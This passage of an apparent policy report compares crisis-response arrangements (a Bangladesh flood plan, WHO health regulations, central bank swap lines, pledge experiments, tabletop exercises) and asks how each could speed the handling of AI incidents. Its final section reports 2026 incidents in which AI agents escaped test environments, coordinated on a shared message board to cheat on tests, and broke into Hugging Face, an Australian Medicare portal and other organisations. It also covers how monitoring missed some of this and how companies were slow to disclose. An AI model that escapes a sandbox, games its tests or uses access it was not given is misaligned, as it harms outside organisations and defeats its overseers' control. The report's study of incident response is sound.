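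### Bangladesh, July 2020

A real flood provides a better test. In June 2020 UN agencies and the Red Cross agreed on a plan for severe flooding of the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. They decided in advance which forecast would release the money, how much each agency would get, and what each would do with it. *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), the text of the plan, shows that the UN's senior official in the country and the agencies endorsed it on 25 June, and that the UN's emergency relief chief approved it a day later. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) set aside $5.34 million.

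The plan had two triggers. The first was a ten-day forecast that the river was more than 50% likely to exceed 100,000 cubic metres per second over three days, a flow expected about once in five years. This released money for preparations, such as checking lists of recipients. The second was a five-day forecast that the water would rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level, which allowed the agencies to spend the rest. The fund had its approval letters ready, so nobody needed to debate the merits of the grant while the river was rising.

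The first trigger came on 4 July, eight days after the final approval. The fund released $5.2 million, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data, a UN office. The United Nations reported that the agencies had authority to spend within four hours, the fastest allocation in the fund's history. The second trigger followed on 11 July, and WFP sent the first cash on 14 July. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh* reports that about 220,000 people received some form of help within five days.

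In the previous severe flood, in 2019, cash from the same fund reached households 100 days after the peak. In 2020 it arrived on average about a week before the local peak, which Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) calculated from satellite images in *The Importance of Being Early*. Because the same fund paid for both responses in the same country, the comparison is far stronger than a modelled one. But it involves only two floods, and several things changed at once. In 2020 the agencies had a forecast, money set aside, lists of recipients and a way to pay by mobile phone. A written plan would have saved much less time without the money, which might have saved a good deal even without a plan.

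Under the plan, WFP was supposed to pay 55,500 households, but it paid 23,434. It had time to contract only one of 16 mobile payment companies, and it left out households without a working account with that company. Over the whole pilot, including help other than cash, the agencies reached 321,715 of a planned 390,000 people, according to Anticipation Hub's *Bangladesh Rapid Response*.

Pople and colleagues surveyed 6,803 households that were due to receive the cash and compared them with 2,235 from the same lists that missed out because of problems with their accounts. Three months later, children had eaten three meals the day before in about 84% of households with the transfer and 80% of those without it. Life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 2.4 with the transfer and 2.0 without it. Recipients were 23% more likely to have moved their livestock to safety. In a later, smaller survey,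 29% of households without the transfer recalled an adult going a whole day without food during the flood, and recipients were 62% less likely to report this.

The transfers were not randomised. The two groups were similar in most respects the researchers could check, but recipients were slightly better educated, and there was no survey from before the flood. After five months, the recipients' advantage in life satisfaction and children's meals had disappeared, although adults in recipient households were eating better.

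The study's main limitation on response time is that it compares cash with no cash, rather than early cash with late cash. Pople and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of timing by using differences in the day the flood peaked in each village. Each extra day of warning seemed to improve children's meals and life satisfaction very slightly, but neither result remained statistically significant after correction for testing many outcomes. An earlier version of the paper, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021), reported a small and marginally significant gain from receiving the money a day sooner. The pilot therefore shows that agencies can act much faster and that cash before a flood helps, but it is still uncertain how much of the benefit came from the speed.

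UN agencies used the method again in July 2024, when a forecast for the same river triggered the release of $6.2 million (*UN disburses $6.2M to support vulnerable flood-hit families in Bangladesh*, Daily Sun, 2024). According to CERF (2024), reaching a trigger now starts an automated allocation to projects CERF has already approved, and in November 2024 the fund had $108.2 million set aside for such plans.

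Two features of the flood plan would be hard to copy for AI. First, decades of investment in hydrology have made forecasts for this river very accurate, while nobody can forecast an agent's break-in ten days ahead. Second, false alarms did little harm. In past data, the second trigger followed the first in about 40% of cases, the first occurred alone in 30%, and the second occurred alone in the rest. A false first alarm meant some unnecessary preparation, and even a false second one would have given money to poor families. Suspending a hospital's scheduling agent by mistake has no comparable benefit. The two-step design can still be used for AI, and it follows the same logic as the severity levels in the sample arrangement.

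### A 24-hour deadline and COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the International Health Regulations in their present form in 2005, and they contain much of what an AI arrangement would need. Each country must keep a contact point that WHO can reach at any hour. The country must assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours and notify WHO within 24 hours of finding that an event may be an international emergency. If WHO asks about an outbreak, the country must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours.

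These rules bind 196 countries. Under WHO's constitution, health regulations take effect for every member that does not reject them within a set period. This is another way to bring a binding text into force without waiting for each country to ratify it, although in this case two years still passed between adoption and entry into force.

The previous regulations covered only a few named diseases, and SARS, a new respiratory disease, was not among them. The first known patient fell ill in southern China in November 2002, and China reported the outbreak to WHO almost three months later, in February 2003. WHO learned of COVID-19 about three weeks after the first confirmed illnesses in December 2019. The new regulations may have helped, but so did better laboratories, a national reporting system that China built after SARS, and doctors who shared warnings online. WHO also learned of the outbreak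 from a notice that its China office found on the Wuhan health commission's website on 31 December, not through the channel that the regulations had created.

WHO asked China for information on 1 January 2020, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. This breach delayed the response by a day or two, but much longer delays followed. WHO's advisory committee was divided when it first met, and WHO declared an international emergency only on 30 January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed these events in 2021, concluded that WHO could have made the declaration about a week earlier. It was harsher about the many governments that spent February waiting to see how the disease would spread. Even if everyone had met the notification deadline, it would have shortened only a small part of the response.

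### Preparedness scores

The Global Health Security Index, which American research groups and the Economist Intelligence Unit published in October 2019, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second among 195 countries for epidemic readiness. Both went on to have high death rates from COVID-19, though countries that had prepared more should have done better if preparation saves time.

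Najmul Haider and colleagues reported in 2020 that neither the index nor WHO's own evaluations of national readiness correlated with how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues, who compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022, also found that preparedness scores did little to explain infections and deaths. Trust explained more, with fewer infections in countries where people trusted their government and each other.

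Defenders of the index dispute this. Rich countries tend to score well, but they also count their dead more completely and have older populations, and COVID-19 killed older people at much higher rates. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths after adjusting for both factors. Their adjustments are reasonable, and the early studies that used raw death counts probably made preparation look worse than it was. But the argument is mainly about mortality, and a lower death rate may reflect better hospitals rather than a quicker response.

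The scores also record only whether a country has laboratories, laws and plans of its own. They don't measure whether its leaders will use them or whether another government will answer its calls. The scores are therefore weak evidence against agreements between countries, but they give a better reason not to judge an AI arrangement by its paperwork.

### Why a binding rule was not enough

Chatham House describes the international response to COVID-19 as improvisation. WHO was already weak and had no enforcement powers, so it could not take charge. Governments argued over where the virus came from, the public and politicians distrusted the experts, and countries competed for vaccines despite their shared interest in ending the pandemic. In the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, the major economies suffered the same kind of harm at the same time, officials understood how the crisis was spreading,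 and institutions with the authority to act were in place.

This account fits the two cases, but it derives its conditions for success after the fact from three selected crises, and a different set might suggest others. Shared harm seems to matter less than the account suggests, given that COVID-19 hit every major power. It also measures success mostly by whether lasting rules followed the crisis, but a response can be quick and leave no new institution behind, as with WannaCry.

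Their point about blame is the most useful one for AI. Under the health regulations, a government is supposed to report an event that may embarrass it and lead other countries to close their borders to its citizens. An AI company's home government would face a similar choice after a break-in at the company. Central banks and aid agencies have less reason to stay silent, because a central bank that draws on a swap line gets dollars at once and an aid agency that reaches its trigger gets its grant.

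### The savings compared

| Arrangement | Legal form | Stage shortened | Time saved | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow-Washington hotline | Binding agreement | Reaching the counterpart | More than 10 hours per message | A letter in 1962 |
| Standing swap lines | Contracts between central banks | Deciding and acting | 14 days | Korea's temporary line, 2020 |
| Aid agencies' preparations, 2017 estimate | Purchases, training and contracts | Mostly acting | 14 days on average | A modelled response |
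| WFP's preparations, 2026 estimate | Mixed | Mostly acting | 25 days on average | Expert judgement |
| Bangladesh flood plan | Plan approved by UN officials | Deciding and acting | About 100 days | The 2019 flood |
| International Health Regulations | Binding regulations | Detecting and notifying | About two months, cause unclear | SARS, 2002–03 |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of non-binding form. That would require comparing a binding and a non-binding arrangement with the same contents, among parties with similar resources and relations. The Bangladesh plan is the closest to a non-binding arrangement, but the alternative in 2019 was having no such plan, rather than a binding one. The binding arrangements also had no non-binding equivalents to compare them with. The table is therefore no evidence that a treaty with the same triggers and money would have worked more slowly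 once in force.

The Bangladesh plan gives some evidence for the other claim, that informal texts are quicker to put in place. Officials approved it on 26 June and used it on 4 July. A treaty awaiting ratification would have been too late for that flood, but an informal plan would also have been too late if officials had worked more slowly. The plan bound no government, which must have made it easier to approve.

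The effect of preparation is also hard to separate from the effect of money. Most of the days saved in the table are days that people would have spent waiting for dollars, food or cash. An AI incident usually has a different bottleneck, because the engineers who can stop an agent don't need a grant to do it. The flood plan's pre-written approval letter, which reduced a funding decision to four hours, would transfer best to AI. A government could likewise prepare its request to suspend an agent and have the responsible official sign it before any incident.

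Prior trust is the other complication, because the Federal Reserve gave standing lines to close partners. Korea's two lines are the best guide because both involved the same partner. But both were between friendly central banks, and neither required persuading a rival to admit a mistake.

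## Experiments and crisis exercises

An experiment can separate the effect of preparation from the effects of money and trust, because the researcher decides which groups get the arrangement. The most relevant experiments each cover one part of the problem. Some test whether people keep promises that nobody can enforce, and one trial measured whether written rules help a team in an emergency.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

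Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students at a German university play a game about avoiding a shared disaster, in anonymous groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1. Each player had €11 to spend on chips and a separate €20 so that nobody would lose money overall. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost about €15.

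Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges and knew they were non-binding. The players then chose their contributions at the same time. After five practice rounds with changing partners, each group played once for real money.

The game had four versions. In the first, the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the others, the loss was uncertain (between €10 and €20), the threshold was uncertain (between 100 and 200 chips), or both were. A computerised spinning wheel set the unknown values after everyone had contributed.

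| What players did not know | Target proposed | Chips pledged | Chips contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

The chip figures are averages per group. When players knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When they did not, 82% fell short of their pledges in one version and 75% in the other. Players who did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than those who did, but contributed about half as much.

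Players have a financial reason to keep a pledge, even without enforcement, when breaking it would make the group miss the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and all ten players have pledged 15 each. A player who keeps the pledge pays €1 for ten cheap chips and €5 for five expensive ones. The player has €5 left of the original €11 and receives €7.50 from the pool, for a total of €12.50. A player who buys only the ten cheap chips saves €5, but the pool drops to 145 chips and everyone loses €15. That player ends up with €10 plus €7.25 minus €15, or €2.25, which is €10.25 less than for keeping the pledge.

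If the threshold could now be anywhere between 100 and 200, the chance of disaster is 50% with 150 chips in the pool and 55% with 145. A player who breaks the same promise still saves €5, but loses an average of €0.75 from the extra risk and another €0.25 from the smaller pool, so the average gain is now €4. Yet the group would do best if everyone bought all 20 chips, which would remove the risk and leave each player with €10. If everyone stops at ten, disaster is certain and each player's total is zero.

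Economists call a promise "self-committing" if the person who makes it has a reason to keep it once others believe it. Reviewing earlier experiments, Barrett and Dannenberg report that communication often works when players only need to coordinate, but is much less reliable when each player gains by leaving the work to others. In those games, communication works best face to face in small groups, and being able to punish each other also helps. The naval agreement of 1972, with its yearly meetings, fits this finding.

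### Clear triggers and uncertain dangers

Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that cooperation would survive a small range of possible thresholds but fail beyond a certain width, and their laboratory results strongly supported this. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that groups did particularly badly when they did not know how likely each possible threshold was. AI is closer to that case, since nobody has a reliable probability for the point at which an escaped agent becomes impossible to contain. Even so, players who face an uncertain threshold cooperate more than players who face no threshold, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

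These results favour precise triggers, but the threshold in the game is the point where disaster begins, whereas a trigger is a point that drafters choose. Two governments can specify exactly when a call is due without knowing how far an agent can spread before it is too late. A clear trigger shows each side whether the other has kept its word, but it doesn't give either side a reason to keep it. Players in the game knew that everyone would see their contributions at the end, and this alone was not enough to make the pledges hold. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to include agreed "red lines" in their prepared texts. The experiments suggest that such a line will hold best if governments believe that real danger begins close to it.

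Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no measurable harm. Governments that disagree about how bad an AI crisis could be may therefore still be able to keep an arrangement, as long as they all think the possible damage is well above the cost of acting.

Even when players did not know the threshold, the most common contribution was exactly ten cheap chips, from 36% of players in one version and 39% in the other. Roughly another 30% gave nothing. A cheap chip returned only half its price to the buyer while the pool stayed below 100. Many players therefore accepted a small loss to help the group, but not a large one. In an AI crisis, phoning the other side's contact desk would be a similarly small sacrifice, while shutting down a company's main product would be a large one.

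Both groups that failed despite knowing the threshold did so because one member contributed far less than promised. An arrangement that works only if every party does what it promised can likewise fail because of just one, and the risk grows with the number of parties.

The students played once, anonymously, for small sums. Governments deal with each other repeatedly and can retaliate, which should make them more reliable, but they also face pressure from voters and companies. The experiment shows when people keep non-binding promises. Because all four versions of the game allowed pledges and none made them enforceable, it cannot show how much the promises added or whether binding ones would have done better. It also did not measure response time.

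### A checklist in the operating room

Surgical teams sometimes have only minutes to act on rules they learned years ago. *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (Arriaga, Bader and Wong, 2013) studied whether written checklists help teams in simulated emergencies, including massive bleeding, cardiac arrest and severe allergic reactions. Such events are fairly common in a large hospital but rare for any one clinician, as a serious AI incident would be rare for a duty officer.

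Seventeen teams from three hospitals went through 106 scenarios. Each team handled half of its scenarios with checklists and half from memory, and the researchers assigned the scenarios at random. According to Becker's ASC, a trade publication for surgery centres, the teams missed 6% of steps with the checklists and 23% without them. Since every team worked both ways, the difference can't be due to better teams using the checklists. This design is a clear advantage over the comparison between Japan's and Korea's swap lines.

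The trial, however, mainly tested completeness rather than speed. Hoffman explains in *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events* that the events required a fast response, but the study tested adherence to best practice. Relias Media's *Checklist improves crisis management* reports that teams without a checklist took more than 90 seconds to start chest compressions for one dangerous heart rhythm. It gives no comparable time for teams with a checklist, so the figure does not show that checklists saved time. Reading a list might delay the first step.

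Giving complete information could still save time in the hospital case. If the caller forgets to give the network addresses, the company's engineers may spend an hour trying to get them. But medicine already had evidence about the right steps to put on the checklists. Officials have little comparable evidence about escaped agents, so a list could make them more consistent without making them more effective. A surgical team also works in one room towards one goal, whereas the two contact desks may have different interests.

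### Where officials got stuck

AI crisis exercises put people closer to the actual decisions, but with less experimental control. In a tabletop exercise, players receive a fictional crisis and discuss what they would do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND scenario in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, investigators find that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and have spread around the world. The players took the roles of senior US national security officials. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts.

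The players received possible courses of action from fictional staff, but no agreed response plan and no prepared channel to China. If China had launched the attack, they favoured a forceful response that would deter it from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue agent had, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, and in the first half of the exercise they did not know which response was right. All four groups said that a back channel to China, set up in advance, would help against a rogue agent.

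The groups also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. This supports agreeing on default actions that can begin before anyone knows who is responsible. In one run, players noticed that the agents might also have compromised the telephone network. If that happened, a contact desk would need a separate means of communication. The sample arrangement does not provide one.

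*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. Without a clear trigger for a national crisis, the players had trouble deciding whether they were in one, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also found international negotiations too slow to be useful during the crisis, and they relied on whatever information the developer chose to share.

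In the scenario, the government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so to act against the company, ministers had to admit their own failure and damage a strategic asset. A contact desk in another country could face reluctance for the same reasons when it asks that government to suspend a model.

In the second half, the developer of a rival model with similar capabilities had released its weights for anyone to download. That removed the leverage the government had in the first half. The sample arrangement has the same weakness, since it relies on an operator who can stop the agent. If criminals run the model on their own machines, a request to suspend it would not work, and the two governments would have to act against the machines themselves.

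Other exercises point to similar problems. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a later report in the series, covers seven games from June 2025 to April 2026 in which China exploited American unrest over AI. Players struggled to attribute the campaign in time, and mechanisms for coordinating with allies were underdeveloped. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, used a scenario about an AI-generated virus in ten exercises with 119 participants. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation that started with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, draws on a day-long exercise with the Canadian government in spring 2025 and calls its findings preliminary.

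### Findings and impressions

Observers saw players disagree about attribution or spend time on definitions. Players and organisers thought that a back channel or an agreed threshold would have shortened the response. Their opinion is informed, particularly when it comes from people who have held the jobs being simulated, but these exercises did not test it.

The format also encourages such conclusions. RAND's notetakers were looking for capabilities and "playbooks" (prepared response plans) that players asked for or seemed to need. Observers who look for gaps in an exercise will nearly always find some. They are less likely to discover that a plan would have been useless or would have led the group into a mistake.

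The time players take in a crisis game does not show how long a real response would take. RAND's game fits more than a week of crisis into two hours, and players do not have to wait for a lawyer, wake a minister or find an engineer. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, which is reasonable when developing a game but makes the groups harder to compare.

Large cyber exercises are better suited to timing a response than discussion exercises, because teams defend simulated networks. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) reports on NATO's Cyber Coalition, a seven-day exercise with some 1,800 participants from 34 countries. An organiser on the Irish side said that one of Ireland's two teams lost control for 10 or 15 minutes before recovering, while the other never lost control. This roughly measures the effect of an attack, but it can't show whether a prior agreement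 made any difference. The newspaper also found that AI played a surprisingly small part in the exercise.

In October 2026 the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors agreed to simulate AI-driven attacks on the financial system. They intend to use the results to update their response manuals, according to The News International's *G7 finance leaders agree to simulate AI cyberattacks after IMF warning*. AI companies are rehearsing as well. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's teams work through a range of scenarios, but the statement included no results. Part of the companies' planning concerns how to deal with Congress after a disaster rather than how to stop one.

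### A direct test

A direct test would combine the random assignment of the checklist trial with the simulated networks of a cyber exercise. Researchers could recruit pairs of teams, each pair representing two governments. Each team would have a duty officer, a senior official and a lawyer. Another team would play the company's engineers. The researchers would assign the pairs at random to four groups:

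| Group | What the pair receives beforehand |
|---|---|
| No text | Joint training on cyber incidents |
| Draft only | The same training, and a text that neither side has accepted |
| Non-binding | The same training, and the same text, accepted as non-binding |
| Binding | The same training, and the same text, accepted as binding |

Comparing the first and third groups would show whether an agreed arrangement saves time. The second group would show whether an unaccepted draft saves nearly as much, and the fourth would show whether legal form matters. Everyone would receive the same joint training, so that the pairs with an arrangement would not also know each other better than the other pairs did.

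A few weeks later, each pair would face the hospital incident at an unexpected hour. Observers would time the whole response and each of its six stages. Teams would have to lose points for unnecessary shutdowns, or they would learn to switch everything off immediately. Some incidents should therefore be false alarms. In others, the company's government should have a strong reason to stay silent, or the first caller should be lying.

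Such a test needs far more teams than most exercises have. Suppose response times typically differ from the average by about an hour (a standard deviation of one hour). To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-hour saving at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 17 pairs in each group, or 68 in all. Detecting a half-hour saving would take about 64 pairs in each group. Researchers would need fewer if each pair played both with and without the arrangement, as the surgeons did with their checklists. But officials can't forget an arrangement they have already used, so the order of play would affect the result.

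The binding group would be the hardest to make realistic. Organisers can fine a team for breaking the agreement, but an automatic fine is stricter than most treaties. If they only tell the players that the text is a treaty, the players know they will face no penalty for breaking it. The test would therefore measure the value of preparation much better than the value of legal form.

Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players ready-made playbooks and asking for criticism. At little extra cost, RAND could give the playbooks to half of the groups, chosen at random, and use the rest as a comparison group. Researchers have already used wargames to compare decision-makers. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared human experts with language models in a simulated US-China crisis. Language models could play hundreds of rounds, enough to detect small effects, but the results would apply to governments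 only if the models behaved like officials.

Two governments that already have contact desks could also test them in ordinary conditions by making unannounced calls at random hours and recording how long it takes to reach someone who can act. These tests would give real response times for one stage of the process, at least while the two governments are on speaking terms.

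## Where time was lost in the AI incidents of 2026

AI agents broke into the computers of several organisations in 2026, and company reports and official documents give dates for many of the steps that followed. These incidents provide real response times for the six stages, from detection to action, but there is no comparison group. The companies had few rules to follow. In September OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

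### Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and use security weaknesses. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but some reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their tests, and broke into its systems. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

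Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* takes the date the attack ended from Hugging Face's account.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert shows agents scanning OpenAI's research network; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal server, and takes it offline |
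| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert shows suspicious activity inside OpenAI |
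| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

The first effective action came about two days after detection, when Hugging Face ended the attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Most of that time was therefore spent on the last stage, acting. As with WannaCry, the defenders did not need to know who was behind the attack to stop it.

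It took another week to establish whose agents were responsible. By then the agents had lost their access to Hugging Face, but the tests were still running. On 19 July agents broke out of their environment again and got into OpenAI's own cloud systems. Some regained administrator access with material left over from the earlier intrusion. If OpenAI had known on 13 July whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, it could have stopped the tests six days sooner.

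OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch on 17 July, three days before either knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. When they compared evidence on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face already had that name on 17 July, a rule that both sides exchange network addresses at first contact might have saved three days. Following the rule would have taken almost no effort, but it would have worked only if OpenAI had treated the conversation as a possible incident of its own rather than a customer's enquiry.

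The longest delay came before the attack, in deciding how to respond to an alert. On 27 June responders traced the alert to a test whose agents were using an internal server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test could go on, and the attack on Hugging Face began 14 days later. Information also spread slowly inside the company. One internal team had seen agents using a message board around 26 May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that it existed or why it mattered.

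OpenAI has since adopted what amounts to a default action. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert. Had the 30-minute rule applied on 27 June, the test would probably have stopped that day, but a brief pause might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI did interrupt the tests on 5 July, and the agents found another way out a day after the tests resumed. To prevent the attack, the pause would have had to last until someone understood what the agents were doing.

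There is little outside evidence on these delays. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of investigation at OpenAI's offices, carried out for METR, which evaluates AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but not the decision of 27 June or the week it took to identify the agents, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of those.

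### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is better documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the response. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of past tests and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2:42 am on 10 September.

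| Interval | Length | What held up the response | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Nobody had noticed the breach | Detect |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI wanted more facts before telling anyone | Agree what may be shared |
| 10 to 11 September | 1.5 days | The email lay unread in a public inbox | Reach the counterpart |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | A weekend, then checks on the report | Decide |
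| Total | 88.5 days | | |

Attribution took no extra time because OpenAI found the breach by searching its own agents' records. Services Australia also acted quickly, taking the portal offline on the day it confirmed the weakness.

The government received notice 83 days after the breach. Counting from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email, gives 84 days because it mixes two time zones. OpenAI took at least 29 days to give notice, counting from its record of 12 August, but it may have learned of the breach earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the discovery only to August. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 1 August, detection took 43 days and notice took another 40.

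At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". The delay does not fit neatly into the six stages, because OpenAI was deciding what to share before those affected knew there was anything to discuss.

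After four weeks of checking, OpenAI still sent the agency an inaccurate notice. The email said that the company had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI published an apology, quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, that listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An early call, even with incomplete information, would have served the agency better than this email.

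OpenAI had a way to reach senior officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, nearly three weeks after the security team's record. The breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. Altman may not have known about it. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the hearing staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. A phone number for the right ministry would not have helped unless someone had also told staff that the ministry needed to know.

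The portal was closed five and a half days after the email. The public inbox, which the agency's cyber team checked once a day, accounted for only one and a half of those days. A weekend and the work of confirming the weakness took up the rest. Staff rated the incident "low" in impact and did not brief the minister's advisers for a week.

That rating made sense as a measure of damage, since OpenAI had reported no access to patients' records. But it led staff to handle the case as an ordinary software weakness. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September, nine days after the email. If the trigger had been based on what the agent did, such as entering a government system without permission, the first person to read the email could have called them at once.

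Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had been doing until a briefing with OpenAI on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). They also had to negotiate publicity during the response. On 18 September a minister's aide asked when OpenAI might disclose the breach publicly, and the agency's security chief said he would seek a promise that the company would publish nothing without mutual agreement. A prior arrangement could have settled that question too.

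The slow response seems to have done little direct harm, because OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept its access. However, the weakness stayed open for 88 days to anyone else who found it.

### Other incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The earliest breach therefore went undisclosed to the public for three to four months. Nobody can tell how much of that time came before detection and how much after without knowing when Anthropic found the breaches. Slow detection seems likely, since Anthropic also searched hundreds of millions of past transcripts after the Hugging Face attack, but the public evidence would be the same if Anthropic had found the breaches early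 and decided late to disclose them.

Google had the same problem. Its Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a security test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian report from September. Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

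Earlier in the year, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story, and that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. This delay, like the 29 days in the Medicare case, came after detection.

Some milder cases have firmer dates. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of models behaving in unintended ways, such as using an access key without permission. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts &amp; deception* gives discovery dates that include 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, which were 114, 69 and 38 days before publication. These intervals measure the public's wait rather than a victim's, and some of the cases had no outside victim.

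### What an agreement could have cut

If OpenAI had followed the sample arrangement and called a staffed desk within an hour of finding the Medicare breach, the 29 days and the day and a half in the inbox would have shrunk to about an hour. The total would have fallen by about a third, from 88.5 days to 58. If OpenAI had instead noticed the breach within a day, with nothing else changed, the total would have fallen by 60%, to about 35 days. Both changes together would have cut the total to five days.

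Better monitoring would have saved more time than an agreed contact, though neither would have been enough alone. The calculation also overstates how much the sample arrangement would have helped, because that arrangement is between governments. It counts time from when a government suspects something, and for those 29 days the knowledge was inside a company. To shorten that period, OpenAI would have had to take part in the arrangement or have a separate duty to tell its own government.

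According to KBC, Kwon said that OpenAI told the state government of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours, compared with 83 days in the earlier incident. By then the company was monitoring its models in real time during tests and had decided to notify people before it fully understood an incident. Neither change needed an agreement between governments. The comparison is rough, because the 48-hour figure comes from OpenAI, the two changes came together, and the company was under intense public pressure.

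OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which checks the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, when it knew what to look for. Alerts had reached staff on 27 June and 5 July without preventing the attack, so an earlier warning would have helped only if someone had then kept the tests stopped.

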